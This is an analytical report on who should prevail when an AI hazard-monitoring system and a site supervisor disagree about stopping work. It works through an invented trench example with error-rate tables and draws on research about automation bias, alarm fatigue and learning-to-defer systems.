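# Who prevails when an AI system and a site supervisor disagree about workplace safety

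## AI outputs, supervisors and the two kinds of disagreement

On most worksites one person, called a foreman, shift boss or charge hand depending on the trade, runs the job. Part of the role is to watch for danger and stop work when it appears. Employers now also install AI systems to monitor the same work. These systems flag hazards on video, predict failures, score risk and in some cases stop machines by themselves. Sooner or later the system and the supervisor will disagree, and the crew can follow only one of them.

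In this report, an AI output is an alert, risk score, recommendation or automatic action from an AI system. The site supervisor is the person in charge of the work and the crew where the work happens. The deference hierarchy is the order that settles which of the two prevails when they disagree. An employer may write it down, or it may exist only as habit. A precedence rule is a single entry in the hierarchy that fixes who prevails for one kind of decision.

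An AI output is an estimate based on patterns in data. It can be wrong even when the equipment works properly, and a person can have good reason to dispute it. An ordinary interlock, such as a gate switch that cuts power to a press, is not an AI system in this sense because it responds to one fixed condition.

### What the systems do

Camera systems analyse video of the work area and flag hazards they recognise, such as a missing helmet, unsafe lifting or a vehicle about to hit something. The UN's labour agency, the ILO (2025), describes a Turkish employers' project, begun in 2022, that supports 200 companies with one such product. The companies reported fewer accidents, but the ILO doesn't say how many fewer or compare them with sites without the cameras.

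Fatigue detection systems monitor workers themselves. Cameras in vehicle cabs monitor drivers for drowsiness and distraction and alert them at once, while straps inside a helmet or cap track the wearer's alertness.

Other systems predict problems. AIHA's *Using AI to Enhance OEHS* (2025), guidance from a US association of occupational health and safety specialists, describes models that use machine data to forecast when a part needs maintenance, before a breakdown puts anyone at risk. Seoul's city government runs a scheme for small and medium-sized building sites in which sensors and AI look for structural risks and breaches of safety rules, and alert supervisors directly. According to the ILO, the recruitment company Adecco introduced a tool in France in October 2024 that weighs more than thirty factors about a temporary worker's assignment, so that the employer can add training or an inspection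 before the shift begins.

Some AI systems act without waiting for anyone. AIHA mentions cameras that disengage equipment when a worker lacks the required protective gear. It also expects a growing role for agents, AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal on their own. In its example, an agent detects a spike in an airborne contaminant, warns the employee, texts the safety team and drafts an exposure notice for the clinic. An agent might also switch on a ventilation fan or withhold a work permit, and AIHA warns that people may struggle to work out afterwards why it did so. The same guidance describes the safety uses of AI in general as emerging capabilities, not yet mature products.

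### How common they are

The main US figures come from *The Safety Shift* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer, which sells Enablon safety-management software, and the National Safety Council, a non-profit. In February and March 2026 they surveyed 1,053 people online who manage environment, health and safety (EHS) or support those who do. Twenty per cent reported extensive AI use in their EHS programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, 16% pilots or exploration, and 2% no use.

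These numbers probably overstate how often an AI output reaches a supervisor in the middle of a job. The respondents were senior safety and operations staff, managers of safety teams and a few IT specialists, and the survey did not target the people who run crews. "AI use" also covers many kinds of task. NAEM's *The State of AI in EHS and Sustainability* (2026), a benchmarking survey of EHS and sustainability professionals, drew responses from 109 companies. Its sponsor, the software company Cority (2026), reports in a summary that 94% of organisations use AI tools, but that most apply them to tasks such as summarising regulations and drafting procedures. Predictive risk modelling and autonomous hazard detection, the uses that matter here, remain rare. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP, 2026) called adoption "underway but still early" in February.

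Workers report less monitoring than the managers' figures might suggest. *OSH Pulse* (2025), a survey by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, covered 25,688 workers, who were interviewed in spring 2025. Eighteen per cent said digital technology monitors noise, chemicals, dust or gases in their working environment, and 7% said it monitors their own heart rate, posture or the like. The question covered all digital technology, so the shares for AI alone can be no higher. AI adoption also differs by industry. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026) lists energy and chemicals, oil and gas, manufacturing and IT as the leaders, and does not name construction among them.

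None of these figures measures how often disagreements occur. However, in Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council's survey, 44% of respondents plan to rely on automation or AI to help make up for departing staff, which suggests that the people best able to disagree with an AI system may become scarcer. Respondents also put skills in AI, technology and data above field experience when asked what junior safety staff will need.

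### A trench, and how strongly an output binds

The discussion uses one invented example throughout. A crew is laying pipe in a trench. Sensors in the ground and a camera at the trench's edge send data to an AI system that predicts whether the walls are about to move. The supervisor stands a few metres from the crew with a tablet that shows the system's output. Seoul's scheme, which alerts supervisors to structural risk, is the most similar of the real systems described above.

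The same prediction can reach this site in forms that leave the supervisor very different amounts of room.

| Strength | What happens at the trench | What the supervisor must do to go the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The tablet shows wall movement in millimetres and a risk score | Nothing in particular, since the output proposes no action |
| Recommendation | The tablet shows "clear the trench" | Decide otherwise |
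| Default | The permit to work in the trench lapses unless someone gives a reason to keep it open | Record a reason before work goes on |
| Automatic action | A siren sounds and the system cuts power to the excavator | Countermand the action, if the system allows it |

The last row covers two arrangements. If the supervisor can press a button and restore power, the system acts first but the supervisor makes the final decision. If nobody on site may restore power at that moment, the output is a binding automatic action. Much of the dispute about machine authority concerns this second arrangement. A purchaser who asks only whether the product "stops machines automatically" will not learn which arrangement it uses.

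An AI output's formal status can differ from its influence in practice. A recommendation works much like a default if head office queries every departure from it, and a default works like information if the form accepts "OK" as a reason for overriding it. Defaults also have to be built into a procedure, which in many firms is still on paper. Just 30% of respondents to the survey by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council had digitised their permit-to-work systems, which authorise hazardous jobs to begin.

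### Disagreement A and disagreement B

In disagreement A, the system signals a stop but the supervisor judges the trench safe. The supervisor may have just checked the shoring, the frames that hold the trench walls apart, and found it tight and the soil dry.

In disagreement B, the system shows no danger but the supervisor wants to stop work. The supervisor may have seen water starting to seep in at the foot of one wall, or may have only a strong feeling that something has changed since the morning.

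An override is a decision to act contrary to an AI output. A supervisor who dismisses an alarm (disagreement A) overrides the system, and so does one who orders workers out of a trench while the tablet shows a low risk score, though people usually picture only the first case. Whether stopping work counts as an override depends partly on the display. A system that only raises alarms gives no output when it detects nothing, so a stop doesn't contradict it. If the system shows a permanent green light, anyone who wants to stay on schedule can cite the light as a reason to keep working.

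A decision to continue or stop work can go wrong in two ways. A missed danger occurs when work continues despite a real danger, and a false stop occurs when work halts although there is no danger. These terms describe the outcome, not who caused it, because the system and the supervisor can each cause either one.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to overlook what the system fails to flag. In disagreement A, the bias pushes the supervisor towards clearing the trench, which may be a mistake but is seldom a deadly one. Overlooking what the system fails to flag is more worrying, because it can prevent disagreement B from arising. A supervisor who trusts the clear screen stops looking at the walls and never forms a contrary view. The ILO gives a similar warning that malfunctions and transmission errors can delay alerts, and that the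 risk of accidents rises if workers rely on the warnings instead of keeping watch themselves. A precedence rule cannot fix this problem, because it applies only when there are two judgements.

Safety managers also worry about overreliance on AI in place of human judgement. Respondents to the Wolters Kluwer and National Safety Council survey named this concern most often, at 51%, and the figure was 65% in organisations that felt less ready for AI.

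### Deciding, answering for it, and knowing more

Arguments about who should prevail at the trench tend to slide between three questions: who decides, who is responsible afterwards, and who knows more.

Formal authority is the right to decide on paper, while effective authority is the power to decide in practice. A supervisor may have the formal right to keep the crew working but never use it, because every override of the AI system brings a phone call. Some workers already report losing effective authority, with 16% in the EU-OSHA survey saying that digital technology reduces their ability to make decisions about how they do their work.

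Responsibility concerns who answers for the result after the event. AIHA holds that practitioners will always be responsible for the information they communicate, and that "The AI did it" will never be an acceptable excuse. Having the person who answers for the result also make the decision may well be the fairest arrangement, but it needs a further argument. An employer can let a machine cut the power and still carry the legal duty to keep the crew safe. It is worse when a supervisor takes the blame after the system has left them no room to decide, which can also happen.

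Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council report that safety professionals want AI to inform decisions and not to replace human accountability. This wording combines two questions, who makes a decision and who answers for it. It also offers little guidance on the lower half of the table above, where the output does more than inform. Their practical advice is better, because they tell employers to define explicitly where AI informs a decision and where human judgement remains essential.

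At the trench, the supervisor and the system each have evidence the other lacks. The sensors detect movements of a millimetre all day, but only at the points where someone installed them. The supervisor knows that a lorry parked near the edge an hour ago and that the soil changes colour halfway along. Even if the system were right more often over a thousand trenches, the supervisor could still be right about this one, because the supervisor may know something that is missing from the data. Better knowledge also does not automatically bring authority. A soil engineer on the phone may understand the ground better than anyone present and still have no power to order the crew out.

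### Why A and B may need different rules

If the employer's rule is "the system prevails", the cautious option wins in disagreement A: the crew leaves, and if the system was wrong the result is a false stop. In disagreement B, the crew stays in a trench that its supervisor wanted to empty, and if the system was wrong the result is a missed danger. Under "the supervisor prevails", a mistaken supervisor causes a missed danger in A and a false stop in B. Neither rule treats risk consistently, so an employer who cares more about collapsed trenches than lost hours will find each rule right in one disagreement and wrong in the other.

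The evidence behind the two judgements also differs. In disagreement A, the alarm comes from a reading at a particular place, which the supervisor can go and inspect. In disagreement B, a clear screen may mean that the ground is stable, that it is moving where there is no sensor, or that a sensor has failed. AIHA gives further reasons to treat the absence of an alarm with care. The usefulness of camera systems depends largely on how representative their training data are, and camera placement affects the results. A model trained on the output of other models can also underestimate the probability of rare but harmful events, such as a wall collapse.

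Stopping work delays the job, costs money and annoys people, so the supervisor in disagreement A has an incentive to judge the trench safe. In disagreement B, the supervisor wants to stop despite that incentive, which is some reason to take the judgement more seriously. This is not a strong inference, because a supervisor may also stop work out of fear of blame or because of a bad experience on a different site.

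There is still a case for a single rule, because a crew under stress can remember one sentence more easily than two. False stops can also create danger, since a crew that has climbed out for nothing five times may be slow to move on the sixth, and a trench left half-shored overnight can be more dangerous than one the crew finishes and fills in. Whether these drawbacks outweigh the case for separate rules depends on how often the system and the supervisor each err, and in which direction.

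## The possible rules for settling a disagreement and the errors each produces

In each of the two disagreements at the trench, the crew can either climb out or stay in, so there are four possible fixed rules, plus the option of asking somebody else.

Under "the AI prevails", the crew leaves the trench in disagreement A, when only the system calls for a stop, but stays in disagreement B, when only the supervisor does. "The supervisor prevails" reverses these outcomes. The crew leaves in both cases under "either may stop", also known as the stop-wins rule, and stays in both under "both must agree", which requires the system and the supervisor to call for a stop together. Under "a third person decides", someone such as a soil engineer on the phone settles the dispute and can side with either party.

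Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for industrial plants face a similar choice when they combine two sensors. They call "either may stop" one-out-of-two voting and "both must agree" two-out-of-two voting. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, advises designers to consider how the equipment fails, how much safety the process needs and what a spurious trip (a false stop) would cost. The parallel helps with calculating error rates, but a supervisor, unlike a sensor, might change their mind after seeing the other assessment.

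### Errors over 1,000 shifts

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rules behave. Suppose the trench is dangerous on 10 of 1,000 shifts. The system detects 90% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe shifts. The supervisor detects 80% of dangers and wrongly wants to stop on 5% of safe shifts. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each type of shift, dangerous or safe, so an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely.

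If the AI prevails, only its errors matter. It misses 10% of the 10 dangers and raises false alarms on 10% of the 990 safe shifts. If the supervisor prevails, the corresponding rates are 20% and 5%. If either can stop work, the crew stays in danger only when both miss the danger, which has a 2% probability (0.1 × 0.2), but work continues on a safe shift only when neither objects (0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%). If both must agree to stop, the crew escapes a danger only when both detect it (0.9 × 0.8, or 72%), and a false stop occurs only when both raise a false alarm (0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%).

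| Rule | Disagreement A | Disagreement B | Missed dangers per 1,000 shifts | False stops per 1,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI prevails | Crew leaves | Crew stays | 1.0 | 99 |
| The supervisor prevails | Crew stays | Crew leaves | 2.0 | 49.5 |
| Either may stop | Crew leaves | Crew leaves | 0.2 | 143.6 |
| Both must agree | Crew stays | Crew stays | 2.8 | 5.0 |

No rule produces both the fewest missed dangers and the fewest false alarms. The "both must agree" rule misses more dangers than either party would alone, even though it adds a second check. Kenexis warns managers about the same problem in plant shutdowns. Two-out-of-two voting is cheap and causes few spurious trips, but it is twice as likely to fail as a single device.

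### How likely danger is once the two disagree

Disagreement A occurs on 1.8 dangerous shifts (10 × 0.9 × 0.2) and about 94 safe ones (990 × 0.1 × 0.95), so the probability of danger is 1.8 in 95.9, or 1.9%. Disagreement B occurs on 0.8 dangerous shifts and about 44.6 safe ones, so the probability of danger is 1.8%.

So a supervisor who dismisses the alarm in disagreement A will be right about 98 times in 100. But the danger is still almost twice as likely as on an average shift, and much more likely than when neither the AI system nor the supervisor objects, when the chance is about 1 in 4,200. When both want to stop, the chance is 59%.

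Whether a 1.9% chance of danger justifies a stop depends on how much harm each error does. Clearing the trench in every case of disagreement A prevents 1.8 missed dangers but causes 94 false stops, or about 52 for each missed danger prevented. Stopping is therefore right in A if a missed danger does more harm than about 52 false stops. In disagreement B, the threshold is about 56.

With these numbers, the rule that does the least total harm depends on how many false stops are as bad as one missed danger. "Both must agree" is best below 52, "the AI prevails" is best between 52 and 56, and "either may stop" is best above 56, so "the supervisor prevails" is never the best of the four.

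That last result depends on the assumption that an alarm does not change the quality of the supervisor's judgement. Suppose instead that the supervisor responds to an alarm by climbing down to check the shoring, and then overlooks only 1% of the dangers the system has flagged. Disagreement A then contains 0.09 dangerous shifts instead of 1.8, and clearing the trench causes more than 1,000 false stops for each danger avoided. "The supervisor prevails" becomes the best rule over a very wide range of assumptions about how much worse a missed danger is than a false stop. Much of the case for letting a supervisor overrule an alarm therefore depends on whether they check the trench first.

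The thresholds also depend on how common danger is. If the trench were dangerous on 1 shift in 1,000, they would rise to about 527 false stops in A and 562 in B. A missed danger does not always kill someone, because an unstable wall may hold until the crew has gone home. If one missed danger in ten buries somebody, stopping in A (with the original numbers) is right when a burial is worse than about 520 false stops. If each false stop idles a crew of four for half an hour, that is a little over 1,000 hours of labour, which few people would weigh against a life. This count leaves out the possibility that repeated false alarms slow a crew's response to a real one.

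### When the errors are not independent

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the supervisor and the AI system judge independently. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes this as an idealised setting in which neither the person nor the algorithm has access to the other's output when forming a judgement. A supervisor holding a tablet has probably seen the system's output before making a judgement, which would violate the assumption.

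Suppose that the supervisor, seeing no alert, overlooks half the dangers they would otherwise have caught. The system misses 1.0 danger per 1,000 shifts, of which this supervisor catches 0.4 instead of 0.8. Missed dangers triple from 0.2 to 0.6 under "either may stop" and rise from 2.0 to 2.4 under "the supervisor prevails". They don't change under the other two rules, because neither lets the supervisor stop work when there is no alert.

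A manager could easily miss this loss because the system and the supervisor would seem, in the records, to agree more often. If the supervisor looks at the walls half as often, their mistaken stops halve along with their correct ones, and disagreement B falls from 45 shifts in 1,000 to about 23.

Even a supervisor who never looks at the tablet may share some of the system's blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that teams of programmers working separately still made correlated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. A wall that collapses without first moving or cracking would also be hard for everyone. In the worst case, the supervisor misses every danger that the system misses. "Either may stop" then leaves 1.0 missed danger, the same as "the AI prevails",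 and adds about 45 false stops. Plant engineers call this common-cause failure, and GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an engineering textbook, identifies it as a way for one-out-of-two voting to fail.

There is some reason to expect a person's errors to overlap less with an AI system's than with another person's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people and AI systems learn from different data by different processes, and points to doctored images that reliably fool classifiers but affect human viewers only under severe time limits, and then much less. This evidence comes from image classification and may not apply to judgments about soil mechanics. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows that, with each party's accuracy held fixed, the more their errors coincide, the fewer mistakes a handover from the AI to the person can correct. An employer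 therefore needs to know which dangers the system misses and whether the site's supervisors would catch them, which can't be determined from a vendor's detection rate.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, defends the use of imperfect AI in laboratories with the case where human and AI errors are independent. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, the two together miss only 6%. If the researcher is tired and spots only 50%, they still miss only 15%. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, as when people defer uncritically to a wrong output. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Radpour regards as mere friction but which are the main drawback of the stop-wins rule at the trench.

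Shared errors can also mislead people when the supervisor and the AI system agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent and so counts it twice. For example, a supervisor might judge a trench safe because the forecast is dry, then see that the AI system has given it a low risk score. If the score draws on the same forecast, it adds less evidence than the supervisor is likely to think.

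### Judging before looking at the screen

If the supervisor records a judgement before seeing the AI system's output, an all-clear from the system can't influence that judgement. With the invented numbers, this could keep missed dangers under the "either may stop" rule at 0.2 instead of 0.6. The evidence on whether recording a judgement first works comes from medicine and consumer research, not from worksites.

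Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where the researchers expected the reference answers to be most reliable, the radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. All of these differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants. Answering first took no measurable extra time.

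The radiologists who committed first also rarely changed their minds, revising about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. A supervisor who has already declared a trench's walls sound may likewise dismiss the alarm that follows. Having the supervisor judge first therefore suits "either may stop", where the alarm clears the trench even if the supervisor disagrees. Under "the supervisor prevails", it could make disagreement A more dangerous.

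Later research suggests that making a judgement before seeing the AI's gives only partial protection against its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment still moved about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. People may find it easier to shift an estimate partway than to reverse a yes-or-no decision. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries swayed shoppers more when shown before other customers' reviews than after.

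An AI's output can also change how people work before they formally judge anything. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a national breast-screening programme in which the list of cases already showed the AI's "normal" label. Some radiologists read all the "normal" cases one after another in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. A tablet that shows a green icon on its start page would undermine a judge-first rule in much the same way.

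Timing also limits the idea. A supervisor can easily inspect the trench before unlocking the tablet at the start of a shift or after a break. But water may start to seep in during the hours between, while the screen stays clear.

### Calling in a third person

If the soil engineer on the phone is exactly as accurate as the supervisor, errs independently of both parties and rules only when they disagree, there are 0.7 missed dangers and 11.9 false stops per 1,000 shifts. Both rates are lower than under "the AI prevails" or "the supervisor prevails". The arrangement amounts to a majority vote among three. PTQ (2024), a trade journal for the process industries, describes the same pattern in two-out-of-three voting, which reduces both kinds of error but has more dangerous failures than one-out-of-two voting and more false trips than two-out-of-two.

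The gain disappears if the third person has no evidence of their own. An engineer who sees only the tablet's readings will tend to side with the system, so the rule has much the same effect as letting the AI prevail. One who hears only the supervisor's account will tend to side with the supervisor. Photographs of the walls, a soil log or a visit would give the engineer independent evidence.

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested one rule on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye that three specialists had each labelled separately. An AI system and one specialist judged every photograph, and another specialist's label settled disagreements. For diabetic retinopathy, this corrected 90–97% of the AI's false alarms but only 46–54% of its misses. For age-related macular degeneration, it corrected 64–94%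 of the false alarms and 3–30% of the misses.

Correcting an AI error of either kind requires both specialists to be right, so the gap suggests that the cases the AI missed were often hard for the specialists too. Readers working without the AI, but with the same kind of arbitration, caught 97% of diabetic retinopathy overall, yet the specialists caught only about half of the cases the AI missed. When errors are correlated in this way, a third opinion will probably do more to correct false stops than missed dangers. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI. The specialists also recorded their labels before any dispute arose, so they were not answering while someone waited.

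An engineer called in to settle a live dispute usually knows what the AI and the supervisor each think. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists a first opinion on each mammogram, sometimes from an AI and sometimes from a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the radiologists would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't, which supports telling the engineer which view is the AI's. However, the extra scrutiny mainly caught false alarms, and the radiologists also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI.

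When a third person settles a disagreement, the crew has to wait for the decision. On the invented numbers, the system and the supervisor disagree on 141 shifts in 1,000, which at 20 minutes a call adds up to 47 hours of waiting. If the crew waits in the trench, the trench is dangerous on 2.6 of those shifts. If it waits outside, every call stops work for 20 minutes. A rule that a third person decides therefore also needs one of the other four rules to determine where the crew waits.

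*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a machine-learning paper on when to consult a paid expert, states that asking is worthwhile only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. Compared with clearing the trench in every disagreement and keeping it empty for the shift, phoning the engineer avoids about 132 false stops but misses 0.5 more dangers. If the employer considers one missed danger worse than roughly 250 false stops, it does better to stop work and not let the phone call reverse the stop. If it sets the ratio lower, the call is worth making as long as it is quick enough.

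### Authority changes how hard people look

So far the supervisor's 80% has been fixed, but how carefully people look may depend on whether their findings can change the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies this with an economic model. An employer gives the final say to either a worker or an AI system. The worker then chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also their probability of learning what each option is worth. The burden of that effort, g(*e*), rises ever more steeply as *e* increases. The AI learns the same thing with probability *E*. Whichever of them lacks the final say reports what it found, and the decision-maker relies on that report if its own search found nothing.

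The worker and the employer want slightly different things. The worker's favourite option gives the worker a benefit *b* and the employer a fraction α of the most the employer could get. The AI picks the employer's favourite option, which gives the worker only a fraction β of *b*.

A worker with the final say gains from searching even when the AI has found an answer, because they may find an option they like better. They search until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − *E*β)*b*, where *E* is the AI's chance of finding an answer, *b* is the worker's benefit from their preferred option, and β is the share of that benefit they expect from the AI's choice. When the AI has the final say, the worker's findings matter only if the AI has found nothing, so they stop at (1 − *E*)*b*. Since β is at most 1, authority never makes the worker search less. If the cost of effort *e* is *e*²/2, *b* is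 1, *E* is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the worker finds the answer 55% of the time with authority and 10% without it. Athey and colleagues describe the temptation to search less when the AI has the final say as falling "asleep at the wheel".

Effort also falls as the AI improves, whoever has authority. If β equals 1, meaning the worker is as happy with the AI's choice as with their own, who has authority makes no difference to effort. A supervisor presumably shares the employer's wish to avoid a collapse but may care more or less than the employer about finishing on schedule. The incentive argument for giving the supervisor authority is strongest where their interests diverge from the employer's, but that is often also where the employer has most reason to doubt their choice.

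A better AI can leave the employer worse off. With the same cost function and α at 0.8, an employer who gives an AI the final say gains from the AI only if it finds the answer more than 75% of the time. Below that, the worker's lost effort outweighs the AI's help. This is an extreme case, because a worker without an AI would search until certain. Athey and colleagues use this reasoning to identify four kinds of AI. "Replacement" AI is good enough to decide alone, and "augmentation" AI helps a worker who keeps the final say. The other two are designed to keep the worker trying: "unreliable" AI is deliberately less capable than it could be, and "antagonistic" AI makes choices the worker dislikes. An employer would struggle to justify a deliberately worse collapse detector, and scheduled wall inspections would be a more obvious way to maintain effort.

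The model doesn't include a stop-wins rule, under which either the system or the supervisor may stop work, but the same reasoning applies. The supervisor can still act alone on a danger that the system has missed, so looking for one remains worthwhile. Proving that a flagged wall is safe is not worthwhile unless the supervisor also has restart authority, the power to let work resume after a stop. All of this is theory without data, and little direct evidence exists. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

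### Systems that choose who decides

Learning to defer, a more flexible alternative from machine learning, has the system decide case by case whether to answer or hand over to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is that the system hands over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right about it as the system's best guess. The system learns to estimate both probabilities from past cases.

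This rule minimises the total number of errors, which is the wrong goal for a trench. If a missed danger and a false stop each count as one error, "both must agree" is the best of the four fixed rules, with fewer than 8 errors per 1,000 shifts compared with 144 for "either may stop", but it also produces the most missed dangers. An employer would have to make the developer weight the two errors before training, which means deciding openly how many false stops count as much as one missed danger.

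Recent work accounts for changes in a person's reliability over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. They built a system that tracks such changes and tested it on a picture-labelling task, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people. It was about 1 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. Replaying the real people's answers gave similar gains, though for one of the three the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline, and withholding feedback on the person's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. If that held on worksites, a written rule could provide some of the same benefit, for example by ending the supervisor's power to dismiss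 alarms after the tenth hour of a shift.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds that each case handed to a person tires them. Its system counts the cases it has passed to the person and keeps the total within a limit. The system outperformed earlier methods, but the tests again used simulated people, whose fatigue followed curves taken from psychology. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when several experts are available, the system has to learn which of them to trust as well as when to defer, and that this can seriously degrade its own predictions.

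One experiment with real participants suggests a side benefit when a system sometimes declines to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who had seen the AI abstain later accepted 67% of its advice on questions they had first got wrong. Among experts who received advice every time, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. Non-experts showed no such benefit.

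Learning to defer fits disagreement A better than disagreement B, because a system that is unsure about an alarm can pass it to the supervisor, while a system that is confidently wrong about a stable wall passes nothing on, and the supervisor has to speak up unprompted. Mou and colleagues accept that their system takes over more cases when it rates a person as less reliable, which reduces human oversight just when the system itself may be wrong. They want experts to still be able to override it, and employers to use the records of each person's accuracy only for deciding who handles a case, never for monitoring workers.

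## Letting either the AI or the supervisor stop the work

Of the four fixed rules, the stop-wins rule misses the fewest dangers and causes the most false stops, so the case for it has to show that this is a good trade. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- A missed danger costs far more than a false stop.
- The crew can go back to work after a stop, but nobody can undo an injury.
- Two judges whose errors only partly overlap catch more dangers than one.
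- Therefore, either of them should be able to stop the work.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that people keep responding to stops once stops become common.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is hard to dispute at a trench, but it is more open to dispute for some other products that vendors sell as safety alerts. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that watch AI-controlled robots and raise an alarm when a task seems to be failing. One monitor caught 88% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, but that rate would have had to be below about 1% for its alarms to have a net benefit. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the start would have needed a rate below about 3%.

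That calculation was based on robot tasks, not injuries, so its numbers don't apply to a trench. They do suggest weighing the consequences separately for each kind of alert. The same camera may raise alarms about a moving wall and a missing glove, and an employer can sensibly let the wall alarm trigger an evacuation but not the glove alarm.

Some recent field evidence supports the claim that an AI system and human inspectors catch more violations together than either does alone. *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) describes a camera system that ran for four months on a site where two people also carried out routine inspections. The system found 89 of the 96 confirmed safety violations. The inspectors found 32, including 7 that the system missed, or about a fifth of their total. The comparison favours the system because it watched for 24 hours a day, while the inspectors covered 18.

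These figures also give a rough estimate of how many violations both missed. The system found 25 of the inspectors' 32 violations, or 78%. If it found 78% of all violations, its 89 imply a total of about 114, including about 18 that nobody found. That number would be higher if the system and the inspectors tended to miss the same violations. The figures cover only confirmed violations, so they leave out false alarms.

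### When most alarms are false

In the invented trench example, the system raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones per 1,000 shifts, so about one alarm in twelve is true. Even a fairly good detector will produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Designers often accept more false alarms on purpose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach", common in safety-related work, of setting thresholds very low so that the system misses few critical events.

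Some AI models do much worse than the invented system. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested two vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, on still images of construction workers and machines rather than on a live site. On one set of images, one of the models, Qwen, flagged 93% of the hazardous scenes but correctly passed only 11% of the safe ones, largely because it treated almost any worker near a machine as in danger. If 1 scene in 100 were dangerous, an alarm from this model would raise the probability of danger from 1% to about 1.04%, which is almost no help to a supervisor. According to the paper, better prompts or thresholds alone probably won't fix the problem, and evaluations should report how often a model raises no alarm when a worker is near a machine but safe.

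Psychologists have studied responses to unreliable alarms for decades, often with students at computers. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly half the alarms when half were true. The rest tended to answer every alarm or none.

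In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants decided whether to send containers back for rework, with help from an alarm system that inspected each one, while also doing mental arithmetic. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones throughout. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

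In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. When only 10% of alarms were true, they ended up responding to about 16% of them. When 70% or more were true, they responded to almost all. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. This was a reasonable way to score points, since missing a true alarm and responding to a false one carried the same penalty. In a trench, ignoring a true alarm could do far more harm than stopping work for a false one.

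In the second experiment, 80 people could check the underlying data, which took them away from the arithmetic for about eight seconds. Even when 90% of alarms were false, they checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment changed little. But when people in a fourth experiment had another task to do at the same time, those whose alarms were true only 10% of the time again ignored most of them.

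An alarm that is right one time in twelve is close to the 10% condition. A supervisor who can walk over and look at the wall is like the participants in the second experiment, while one who is also directing lorries and answering the phone is more like those in the fourth. The comparison is loose, because participants lost two points for a wrong decision, whereas a wrong decision on site could kill a colleague.

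The experiments also bear on disagreement B, where the screen is clear. In the second experiment, participants almost never checked the "all clear" signals when 98% of them were right. When 93% were right, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% when they also had the extra task. In the invented example, the trench system's clear screen is right about 999 times in 1,000. This evidence suggests that the supervisor would seldom check it, and so might not provide the second judgment that the stop-wins argument relies on.

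People do not always respond more often to more reliable warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether the sounds were more or less reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

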